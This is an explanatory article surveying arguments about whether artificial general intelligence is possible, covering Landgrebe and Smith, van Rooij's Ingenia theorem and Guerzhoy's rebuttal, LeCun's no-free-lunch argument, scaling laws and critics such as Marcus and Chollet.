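- It assumes that there is a stable function to match, which they doubt in the case of human behaviour.

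They are right that the theorem alone does not show that anyone can build AGI. The doubt about stability is less convincing. People respond differently to the same words on different occasions, usually because something else has changed, such as what the other person said a minute ago. A network can take the earlier conversation as part of its input.

Landgrebe and Smith also dispute the argument that a computer could in principle simulate a brain. They object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture and that modern physics offers very incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or highly idealised settings. Deutsch agreed that his principle is an empirical claim, so their objections justify caution but do not refute it.

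Landgrebe and Smith's most forceful reply is that a simulation needs data nobody can get. To apply the equations of quantum mechanics to a brain, scientists would have to specify the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but only in practice, and they accept that simulation in principle is compatible with their position. A less detailed simulation might also be enough.

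Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one course of events and could not predict an open environment. But a real brain cannot predict an open environment either. If engineers connected a simulated brain to cameras, microphones and a voice, it could respond to events as they happened, just as the original would.

### Must a machine model a brain?

In their book, Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that AGI may not require emulation. He compares the argument to saying that people can reach the moon only by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. An emulation reproduces a system's internal steps, while a simulation only has to produce the same results, which he considers a more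 reasonable goal. A pocket calculator, for example, adds numbers without imitating neurons. Human abilities also vary, so a machine only needs to fall within the human range.

Landgrebe and Smith might answer that intelligence, unlike addition, depends on the whole system. They note that drugs and brain diseases that disturb only part of the brain's functioning can damage our abilities. But a bird with damaged feathers also flies badly, and aeroplanes fly without feathers. The effects of drugs and disease show how much human intelligence depends on the brain working properly, not that every intelligent system has to work the same way.

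Rapaport also objects to the word "impossible". Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. He did this by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They argue that no known kind of mathematics can model complex systems, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to argue against the possibility of a mathematical revolution that would change this. Rapaport points out that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have said much the same about their own subject. Landgrebe and Smith also rely on a textbook that describes complex systems as "algorithmic" and says that people can understand them.

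Landgrebe and Smith wrote in their book that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. That claim has become harder to defend, because language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, although they still make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith describe these systems as partial models that handle mostly correct syntax. But a chatbot that explains a tax rule and then answers a follow-up question about the user's own case is doing much more than producing grammatical sentences.

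### People face the same unpredictable world

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no model can cope with an open and changing world, but people do cope with it. They say the human brain can respond adequately to such a world without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence, which doesn't explain how it works. Since they are materialists, they have to accept that the ability comes from a finite physical organ, and that evolution produced this organ without first writing down a mathematical model. They need some reason why engineers could not produce anything comparable, for example by training a system whose workings the engineers do not fully understand. Their reason is that a trained network is still a mathematical model, but this leaves open why no such model could ever be good enough.

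Rapaport argues that people cope with partial models too. Anyone who tried to take account of every detail of a situation would be unable to act, so ignoring most of it may be necessary for intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith complain that a machine may miss a pun or respond to a cry for help with a routine question, but people under pressure do the same. Landgrebe and Smith also want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, which no human driver is. Rapaport considers it important to ask whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

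Landgrebe and Smith also warn in the book that any approximate model of a complex system will drift exponentially away from reality. Weather forecasts have this problem, so nobody can say whether it will rain in a given town on a given afternoon two months from now. Forecasters therefore take new measurements and start again several times a day. A machine that keeps observing its surroundings can correct its errors in the same way. Cyclists also correct as they go, because they could never plan every movement of the handlebars in advance.

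Landgrebe and Smith add that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, so nobody could ever supply the training data for it. Written text does leave out much of what a carpenter knows, but a robot can collect data by recording what happens when it planes a board badly, even if nobody can put the skill into words.

Landgrebe and Smith identify a real difficulty for machines that learn from past data, which must stay reliable as the world changes. They predict that tests with constantly renewed, previously unseen problems will show that machines cannot cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Recent AI proofs of long-open mathematical problems count against the broadest reading of this prediction, since nobody had written those proofs before. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules and is therefore a logic system. Work in changing,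 open-ended situations would be a fairer test.

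## The argument that learning from human data cannot get there

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can have an adequate mathematical model of a person. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept computationalism for the sake of argument, so they grant that such a model exists in the form of a program that behaves as people do. But they argue that nobody can find such a program by training a machine on examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an impossible amount of time and data.

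Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands, and her colleagues dispute the claim that AGI is close and bound to arrive. They think people who make it confuse what is possible in principle with what is possible in practice, and they quote Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too. Unlike most critics of machine learning, they offer a mathematical proof of what they call the Ingenia theorem.

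### Dr Ingenia's task

The theorem is named after an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real one. Dr Ingenia can repeatedly draw examples of human behaviour, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail, whereas real developers mostly use text from the internet that has lost its context. Dr Ingenia can also use any learning method free of charge, including methods nobody has invented yet.

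Van Rooij and colleagues call Dr Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning. Its main symbols are:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits, so n measures how complex situations can be.
- D is the distribution from which the examples come.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains those that a person might display in situation s.
- A is the algorithm that training produces, and A(s) is what it does in situation s.
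- K is the greatest length the program for A may have, which depends on how much memory Dr Ingenia has.

Given K and a way of drawing examples from D, Dr Ingenia has to find a program for an algorithm A such that

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which A has to beat chance. Training only has to produce such an algorithm with probability δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

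This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours, of which 10 would be human-like, and situations take n = 100 bits to describe. Picking a behaviour at random gives a human-like one 1% of the time. If ε and δ are both 1/n<sup>2</sup>, A has to succeed only 1.01% of the time, and training may fail in 9,999 runs out of 10,000.

### The proof

The proof relies on a more artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each example is a string of n bits with a label, which is either 0 or 1. Someone guarantees that one of two things is true:

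1. A fast program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly.
2. No program of at most k bits, however slow, does noticeably better than guessing. It is right at most 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>c</sup></sup> of the time, where c is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If n is 10,000 and c is one half, the advantage over guessing is less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>.

The task is to tell which of the two is true. This may be hard even though the cases are very different, as a cipher shows. Suppose each label is the first bit of the string after encryption with a secret 128-bit key. A short program that contains the key predicts every label, but to anyone without the key the labels look random, and there are far too many keys to try them all.

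In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as drawing up a large school timetable without clashes. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, which would make Perfect-vs-Chance intractable, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. The Ingenia theorem depends on a slightly stronger form of the conjecture, which also rules out fast methods that make random choices.

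Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method, M, solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k.
3. Run M on examples from this case and test the resulting algorithm on new examples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the algorithm with the best score.
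5. If the best algorithm clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

Suppose M succeeds in one run out of ten and its successful algorithms predict 55% of the labels. The probability that 50 runs all fail is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 0.5%. On 10,000 new examples, a successful algorithm gets about 5,500 right, while a useless one gets about 5,000 and very rarely more than 5,200, so the answer is almost always correct. Since every step is fast, M would provide a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so M cannot exist.

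### Why they call present systems decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia might succeed with trivially simple situations, but would need an "astronomical" amount of time and data for situations as complex as those people face. If the number of examples needed doubled with each extra bit, situations described in 300 bits, or about 38 characters of plain text, would need about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> examples, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe.

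However, if the conjecture is true, NP-hardness shows only that no fixed power of n is enough for every case as n increases. It does not show that the requirement doubles like this, and it gives no figure for situations of any particular size.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that real developers cannot have solved the problem, because their training runs finish. They argue that any system developers produce in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that seems human-like in undemanding tests but behaves differently from people in exponentially many situations. They expect rigorous tests to expose these differences, and say that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. This makes their claim difficult to refute, because they can always attribute a good result to a weak test.

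Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building the parts of a mind separately would not help. If engineers could quickly build systems for language, perception and reasoning, and quickly join them, they would have a fast way to build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. Van Rooij and colleagues still want psychologists to use ideas from computer science to work out which theories of the mind are possible. They object to what they call "makeism", the belief that building a mind is enough to explain it.

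### Guerzhoy's reply

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (November 2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto replied that the proof addresses a different problem from Dr Ingenia's. He points out that D at first stands for the distribution of human behaviour, but the third step of the proof runs M on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with people. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on such data, in which case the proof would fail. The full version of the proof assumes that M learns "regardless of the distribution", which is much more than Dr Ingenia needed.

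Human behaviour is highly structured. For example, chess players follow the rules of the game, so a learner can rule out a huge number of possible patterns before seeing any games.

Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would also rule out things that machines already do. In 2012 a neural network learned to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. But if we treat the photographs as situations and the labels as behaviours, the proof implies that no machine can learn to do this. In case anyone doubts that this problem is solved, he gives the simpler one of telling whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program only has to average the pixels and compare the result with 128, yet the proof would also imply that this cannot be learned.

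The mistake is to apply a result about a whole class of problems to one member of it. Guerzhoy illustrates this with satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables makes a logical formula true. The problem is NP-hard in general but easy when the formula is a list of conditions that each offer at most two alternatives, such as "x is true or y is false". Showing that a particular formula is hard therefore requires examining that formula.

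A single case can never be intractable in this sense. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program for human behaviour exists, so a "learning method" that ignored the data and printed this program would solve Dr Ingenia's problem at once. Nobody knows which program to print, and finding out may be extremely hard, but the theorem does not measure that difficulty.

One possible repair to the proof relies on the fact that it covers only distributions from which a fast program can draw examples, a restriction that, according to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers important. If human thinking is a fast computation, human behaviour belongs to this group. But so does the output of a cryptographic hash function, a scrambling procedure that is easy to run and practically impossible to reverse, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is as hard to learn as that output.

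Someone could answer that people can carry out almost any procedure, including a cipher, so human behaviour must contain patterns that no machine could learn. Guerzhoy doubts that people can run arbitrary procedures in their heads. They usually need pen and paper, and learning may become much easier if the data include what they write down. People also mostly use known procedures, which may appear in the training data as computer code. If the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, neither a machine nor another person will be able to predict the result.

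A proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no learner beats any other on average over all possible problems, but a learner with suitable assumptions can do very well on a particular kind of problem. The network that succeeded on ImageNet applied the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, so it did not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Guerzhoy accepts that people may never find the right assumptions for general intelligence, but nobody has proved that they can't.

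Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem. That year, van Rooij and Guest restated their conclusion more strongly for psychologists in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, writing that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. They did not mention Guerzhoy's objection. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij added that technology companies "won't even be able to get close".

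Van Rooij and Guest allow that AI systems may predict what people do on narrowly defined tasks. They argue that such predictions would not explain human thinking, just as people could predict the tides from tables long before they knew the moon causes them. This argument does not depend on the theorem, but it concerns what psychologists can learn from AI systems, not which problems the systems can solve.

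### What the theorem establishes

If Guerzhoy is right, as the ImageNet example strongly suggests, the theorem still proves that some patterns are easy to generate but impossible to learn in a reasonable time, given the usual conjectures. He describes the theorem this way in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). In his earlier reply, he notes that computer scientists have known this result in outline since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984.

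The theorem therefore rules out a universal learner, a machine that can quickly pick up any pattern a fast program can produce. But people are not universal learners either. Nobody can work out a good cipher by looking at examples of its output, yet we don't conclude from this that people lack general intelligence. A machine with roughly human breadth could have the same limitation.

The low bar in AI-by-Learning is also a weakness when D really is human behaviour. The formal version counts every string of a certain length as a possible behaviour. If the strings stand for replies in a conversation, nearly all of them are gibberish, so picking one at random almost never produces a human-like reply. A program that always answers "Sorry, could you say that again?" easily beats chance without learning anything, because a person might say that in a great many conversations. It is hard to see how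 language models could fail to reach this standard. Van Rooij and colleagues could adopt a stricter one, but they would then have to show that human behaviour is too hard to learn by that standard.

A stricter standard of human likeness might also be the wrong test of general intelligence, because a machine could solve unfamiliar problems as well as people do while using methods no person would think of.

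Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He would rather question P ≠ NP than believe in such a coincidence. It is simpler to conclude that producing such creatures is tractable. This doesn't mean that engineers have the time or resources to do it, since evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and it did not work by imitating examples of human behaviour.

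Children are a closer comparison, because they do learn largely from other people's behaviour, and within a few years. Evolution has prepared their brains for this, but Dr Ingenia may use any method, including one that starts with the same advantages. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, such a method exists. Real engineers don't know how to write it down, and they may not find a substitute.

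Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that machines can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. He also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. Anyone who says that more training is bound to produce AGI would need to show that some computationally feasible method will find the right program, and improving test scores do not show that.

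## The view that no intelligence is general

Most researchers call human intelligence general, even though people are not universal learners. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and was formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects that description. He said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's belief in their own generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

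In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Manyika (2026), LeCun says he is certain that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. But he objects to the word "general", which he thinks describes neither people nor any possible machine.

### Are people specialists?

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, set out the case in February 2026. They consider two reasons for calling human intelligence general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can plan, move around, handle objects and think abstractly. They reply that evolution shaped us for the skills our ancestors needed to survive, and that we underestimate how hard these skills are because they come easily to us. Walking is much harder for computers than chess, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox.

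The second reason is that people can train for almost anything, including medicine, plumbing and chess. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. LeCun says a $30 gadget can beat us because our memory is too small to keep track of many possible continuations of a game.

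Goldfeder and colleagues think we feel general because we cannot see our own blind spots. For example, if someone scrambles the pixels of every photograph in the same way, the pictures contain as much information as before, but people can no longer recognise a cat in them. A simple neural network that ignores where pixels are can learn to classify the scrambled pictures as accurately as the originals.

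Suppose an eye sends the brain a million signals, each on or off, and the brain has to answer yes or no. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible inputs, a number with 301,030 digits, and each could have either answer. A task is one set of answers to all these inputs, and storing an arbitrary set would take 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> bits. A brain can therefore represent only a minute fraction of the possible yes-or-no tasks.

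But no machine that fits in the observable universe could do much better. By this standard, people and chess gadgets are both specialists, so the standard can't be used to distinguish them, though they obviously differ. The chess example is also weak because it concerns strength rather than breadth, and the gadget that beats Carlsen at chess cannot learn to drive.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

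Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI with a goal they call superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do", and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. It need not have these skills at the start, and Goldfeder and colleagues would measure it by how quickly it acquires them.

They acknowledge that this is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. But they refuse to call such an ability general, and they don't want to use human performance as the benchmark. Systems that improve by playing against themselves, for example, can surpass people without imitating them.

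They also expect specialists to outperform generalists. They argue that an organisation with limited energy and computing power will do better if it concentrates on a few tasks than if it spreads its resources over an endless number. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and say that a different AI should fold laundry.

This argument is weaker when there is transfer, which means that learning one kind of task helps a system with another. A student who learns algebra for physics can use it in economics without learning it again. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure, but point out that it can harm performance when the tasks compete for the same parameters.

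SAI also requires great breadth. A system that could learn to beat humans at *any* human task would satisfy most people's idea of AGI. Speed alone is not enough to rank two systems. One might learn only ten kinds of task, in an hour each, while another learns a thousand kinds in a day each. Ranking them also requires deciding which tasks matter, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open what makes a task useful.

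### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also gives a mathematical argument that no intelligence can be completely general. David Wolpert proved a "no-free-lunch" theorem for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready proved one for search in 1997. According to the learning theorem, if every possible labelling of the inputs is equally likely, all learners have the same average accuracy on unseen inputs. With two labels, that average is 50%.

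To see why, suppose there are four inputs, each labelled 0 or 1. There are 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 possible functions (ways to label all four). A learner sees the first three labels and has to guess the fourth.

1. The three labels it sees can form eight combinations, from 000 to 111.
2. Exactly two of the sixteen functions fit each combination. One gives the fourth input the label 0 and the other gives it 1.
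3. The learner sees the same three labels in both cases, so it makes the same guess. It is right about one function and wrong about the other.
4. It is therefore right about eight functions out of sixteen, which is one half.

Guessing at random does not help. If the learner guesses 1 with probability p, it is right with probability p about one function in each pair and 1 − p about the other, so its average accuracy is still one half.

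A "majority" learner guesses the label it has seen more often, while a "minority" learner guesses the rarer one. After seeing the labels 111, the majority learner guesses 1, which is right for the function 1111 and wrong for 1110. The minority learner guesses 0 and gets the opposite results. The two learners are right equally often across all sixteen functions.

The theorem for search is just as strange. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares two programs looking for the lowest point of an unknown function. On average over all possible functions, a program that always moves downhill does no better than one that always moves uphill.

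LeCun concludes that any system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. Chollet had used the theorem similarly in a 2017 essay, where he argued that "general" intelligence does not exist.

### Why the theorem says little about our world

If all sixteen functions are equally likely, each label is like the toss of a fair coin, and knowing the first three doesn't help predict the fourth. The result changes when some patterns are more common than others. Suppose that half the time all four labels are the same, and half the time they are random. The majority learner is then right 75% of the time, because it is always right in the first case and right half the time in the second. The minority learner is right only 25% of the time.

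Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that real problems are full of such patterns, and that very different problems share some of them. Real data sets usually compress well, whereas a random string of bits almost never has a description much shorter than itself. The chance of shortening a random string by even 20 bits is at most about one in 500,000.

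Goldblum and colleagues tested whether one kind of learner can exploit this. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged them as images, and gave them to neural networks designed for photographs. Although the tables had none of a photograph's spatial structure, the networks fitted the correct labels more readily than random ones. For many tables, the researchers also proved mathematically that most of this success would carry over to new cases. This is evidence against the idea that every subject needs its own learner, but it does not show that the same network would be the best choice for all of them.

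Igel and Toussaint explain in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* exactly when the theorem applies to search. If all the problems in a finite set are equally likely, all methods perform equally well only if shuffling the values of any problem always gives another problem in the set. Real landscapes don't meet this condition, because shuffling the heights on a map would put mountain tops next to the sea bed.

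Wolpert agrees that the theorem does not describe the real world. He used equally likely problems as a mathematical tool. But he warns that knowing real problems are not all equally likely does not tell us which learner to prefer. If the world instead produced 0001 or 1110 half the time, the minority learner would be the one that got 75%. Scientists normally prefer whichever method has predicted new data best so far. Averaged over all possible functions, choosing the method that has predicted *worst* would work equally well. Wolpert says that nobody has precisely stated the assumption about the world that justifies the usual choice.

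So every successful learner relies on some assumption about the world, but that assumption can be very broad. Assuming that the future resembles the past in fairly simple ways helps with coins, planets and grammar. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses coin tosses to show that some learners are more general than others in a world with patterns. The table adapts this example and gives the share of guesses that three methods eventually get right on three sequences.

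| Method | Coin that lands heads 73% of the time | Coin that lands heads 7% of the time | Heads, tails, tails, repeated for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess heads | 73% | 7% | 33% |
| Guess whichever side has come up more often | 73% | 93% | 67% |
| Also look for repeating sequences | 73% | 93% | 100% |

Each method does at least as well as the one above it on every sequence, and all three get 50% on a fair coin. A sequence designed to mislead the broader methods could still make them do worse, as the theorem requires, but we seldom meet such sequences unless an opponent is trying to fool us.

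MIRI makes the same point about people. Humans can work on the Moon, although they did not evolve to do so, because the same physical laws apply there as on Earth. They would be helpless in a universe where the past was no guide to the future, but neither humans nor machines have to work in such a universe.

### Hassabis's reply

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun on X in December 2025. As The Decoder reports, he wrote that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence" and that brains are "extremely general". He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, and that such systems can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

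Goldfeder and colleagues reply that it is far from obvious that brains are approximately Turing machines. Even if they are, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can deal with only a tiny share of possible problems.

Hassabis's claim about learning is also too strong if taken literally. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence and always gives an answer, another program can run it and output the opposite of each prediction. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program gets every bit wrong, however much time and data it has. Being approximately a universal machine is also not enough for general intelligence, since an ordinary laptop is one and nobody thinks it is generally intelligent.

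Hassabis had a better argument. He found it amazing that people, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747. These achievements show how far human abilities extend beyond the tasks that shaped them. Goldfeder and colleagues say that we adapt well only within the range of tasks we evolved to handle, but our ancestors never had to design an aircraft or prove a theorem. If that range includes whatever people later manage to learn, the claim that we are confined to it has little content.

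### General over which tasks?

If no system can be general over all possible tasks, anyone who calls a system general has to specify which tasks they mean. Majumdar tried to prove this in January 2026. He considers a system that does well on one task and badly on another. The system meets the standard for AGI if only the first task ever comes up, but not if only the second does.

Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as general, but his proof covers only changes larger than the share of failures the standard permits. Suppose the standard allows a system to fail 5% of its tasks, and the system now fails none. It would no longer qualify if a task it cannot do came to make up 6% of the total, but it would still qualify at 4%.

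He concludes that forecasts of when AGI will arrive are category errors unless they specify the tasks. Marcus and Brundage did specify them, in a list of ten.

The same reasoning applies to people, who would fail any test that consisted mainly of multiplying ten-digit numbers in under a second. But nobody would choose a test with only one kind of task to measure generality, and many comparisons have the same result under any reasonable test. Suppose a person scores 50% on each of 1,000 kinds of task, while a chess program scores 100% at chess and zero at everything else. The person has the higher average unless chess makes up at least half of the test.

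When two systems are closer in generality, their ranking can depend on how the fields are weighted. The even and uneven systems in the five-field exam have the same average when the fields count equally, but any change in the combined weight of the two failed fields puts one system ahead. The word "large" works the same way. An elephant is larger than a mouse by any measure, but Canada is larger than India by area and smaller by population.

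## Whether today's methods are enough

Like LeCun, most AI researchers think that machines could one day match people in every domain, but they disagree about how. Some expect to achieve this mainly by scaling, which means giving a model more computing power, data and parameters without changing the basic method. Others think that current systems lack something that scaling will not provide.

### The case for scaling

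In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each one predicted new text, using an average penalty per token that is lower for better predictions. The penalty fell smoothly as computing power grew more than a millionfold. Each tenfold increase cut it by about 11%, so halving it would take about a million times as much computing power.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind split the penalty, L, into three parts:

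L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 1.69 is the estimated penalty for even a perfect predictor, since nobody can know exactly how a sentence will continue. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the penalty L is 1.94. Ten times as many of both would take about 100 times the computing power and lower L to 1.81. The avoidable part of the penalty, which is the excess over 1.69, would fall by about half, from 0.25 to 0.12, even though L as a whole would fall only slightly.

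Small gains in accuracy can also matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes a 100-step job without a mistake only 13% of the time. At 99.5% accuracy per step, that rises to 61%.

The formula covers only the average penalty, and nobody can use it to work out which abilities a model will have. Supporters of scaling rely on experience, since models that predict text better have usually been better at other tasks too. Gary Marcus objects that such curves are observations rather than laws of nature. In *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, Buntz (2026) reports that Marcus compares them to Moore's law, the long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he says ran out. Marcus also cites Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which disappointed many users, as signs that the gains from scaling are fading. But users' disappointment with these models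 doesn't show that prediction error has stopped falling.

The history of AI provides a second argument. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wrote that researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but search and learning, general methods that could use more computing power, overtook those programs in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Language followed the same pattern. Wright (2026), in an excerpt from his book *The God Test*, quotes a 2018 lecture in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said it works much better to start with a system that has "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever". The system ends up with a great deal of linguistic knowledge that people did not put there.

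Sutton himself doubts that large language models are the way to AGI, and he has publicly praised Marcus for pointing out their limits. Language models learn mostly by imitating what people wrote, while Sutton wants machines to learn from the results of their own actions. His doubts are compatible with his essay "The Bitter Lesson", which supports learning on a large scale but doesn't favor any particular kind of learner.

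Developers have since moved some way in his direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 he expected four sources of progress to keep working until 2028, and finds that all four have done so up to now:

- **Pretraining** on text is the stage that the scaling curves describe.
- **Reinforcement learning** has a model make many attempts at a problem. Software checks the results, and training then makes the successful attempts more likely.
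- **Longer reasoning** lets a model write out its working, notice mistakes and try again before it answers. If each attempt at a proof has a 10% chance of success and a checker can recognise a correct one, 20 independent attempts will produce a proof 88% of the time.
- **A harness** is the software around a model that decides what it sees, remembers and may do, such as opening files or running programs.

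These sources of progress reinforce one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told an interviewer in spring 2026 that better pretraining speeds up the later stages because the model makes fewer mistakes while it tries things out. He considered himself "70 to 80% there" on whether AGI had arrived. But reinforcement learning works best where software can check the answer, for example by testing whether code runs, and software can't easily check whether a business plan is wise.

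### What the critics think is missing

Yann LeCun thinks today's systems lack a world model, which would let them predict the consequences of their actions. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that language models have been so successful "because language is easy", as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*. He said these models can pass the bar exam and write code, but we still have no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere.

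LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, which hopes to develop world models from video. He wants to predict a more abstract description of the next frame, rather than every pixel of it as some video models do. When a car passes a tree, for example, it is useful to predict where the car will be in a second, but not how each leaf will move.

LeCun said he could not imagine building agents, systems that carry out tasks through a series of actions, unless they could predict the effects of those actions. Yet agents based on language models now do hours of software work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert, and measures the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that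 Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Either such agents need no world model, or language models have acquired a partial one. LeCun has been more accurate about the physical world. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but only within set areas, and no robot can take over the housework in an unfamiliar home as a person could.

An earlier argument of his has held up less well. In talks in 2023 he argued that if a model has a probability e of going wrong at each token, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and an answer of 10,000 tokens, that is about one in 22,000, so long answers should almost always contain an error that ruins them. But the calculation assumes that a model can never recover from an error. Developers have since trained models to find and correct their mistakes,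 and letting them write more before they answer has made them better at difficult problems.

Some researchers doubt that video would be enough either. *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), describes the view that a machine must act in the world to learn how to act. A system that only watches learns which things tend to occur together, while a robot that pushes a cup can find out whether the push made it fall. AAAI adds that a body is one way to learn about causes but is not strictly necessary.

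Marcus thinks that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. A rule such as "copy whatever you see" works even on new inputs. In 1998 he described how a simple network could fail to learn this rule. After training on binary numbers that all ended in 0, it could not copy a number ending in 1, because it had never had to produce a 1 in that position. Marcus therefore expects networks to be unreliable outside the range of their training. In a talk in October 2025 he gave newer examples, such as a model that drew five hands when asked for three. He favours hybrid systems with specialised parts, and his favourite AI is AlphaFold 3, which only predicts the structures of molecules.

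Marcus correctly predicted that GPT-5 would be underwhelming. But Todd recounts that Marcus also called a July 2025 forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". Schmidt had predicted the kind of progress in mathematics that followed, and OpenAI announced its proof for the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months after his forecast.

Whether such results count against Marcus's main claim depends on the definition of a hybrid. Language models now write programs and use proof checkers, which apply exact rules to symbols. Marcus can say that this is the combination he recommended. But the models learned to use these tools through training, and nobody had to build symbols into the network. If using such tools is enough, Marcus was partly right about the problem, but the solution was much easier than he suggested.

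François Chollet argues that today's AI lacks the ability to learn new skills efficiently. He expected models that were only made larger to keep failing at puzzles unlike those in their training data. He has also said that OpenAI set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, which Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in large language models. Larger models did badly on his ARC puzzles for years, but models that reason at length now solve most of them. Chollet was right that pretraining alone was not enough, but the improvement still came from extending language models.

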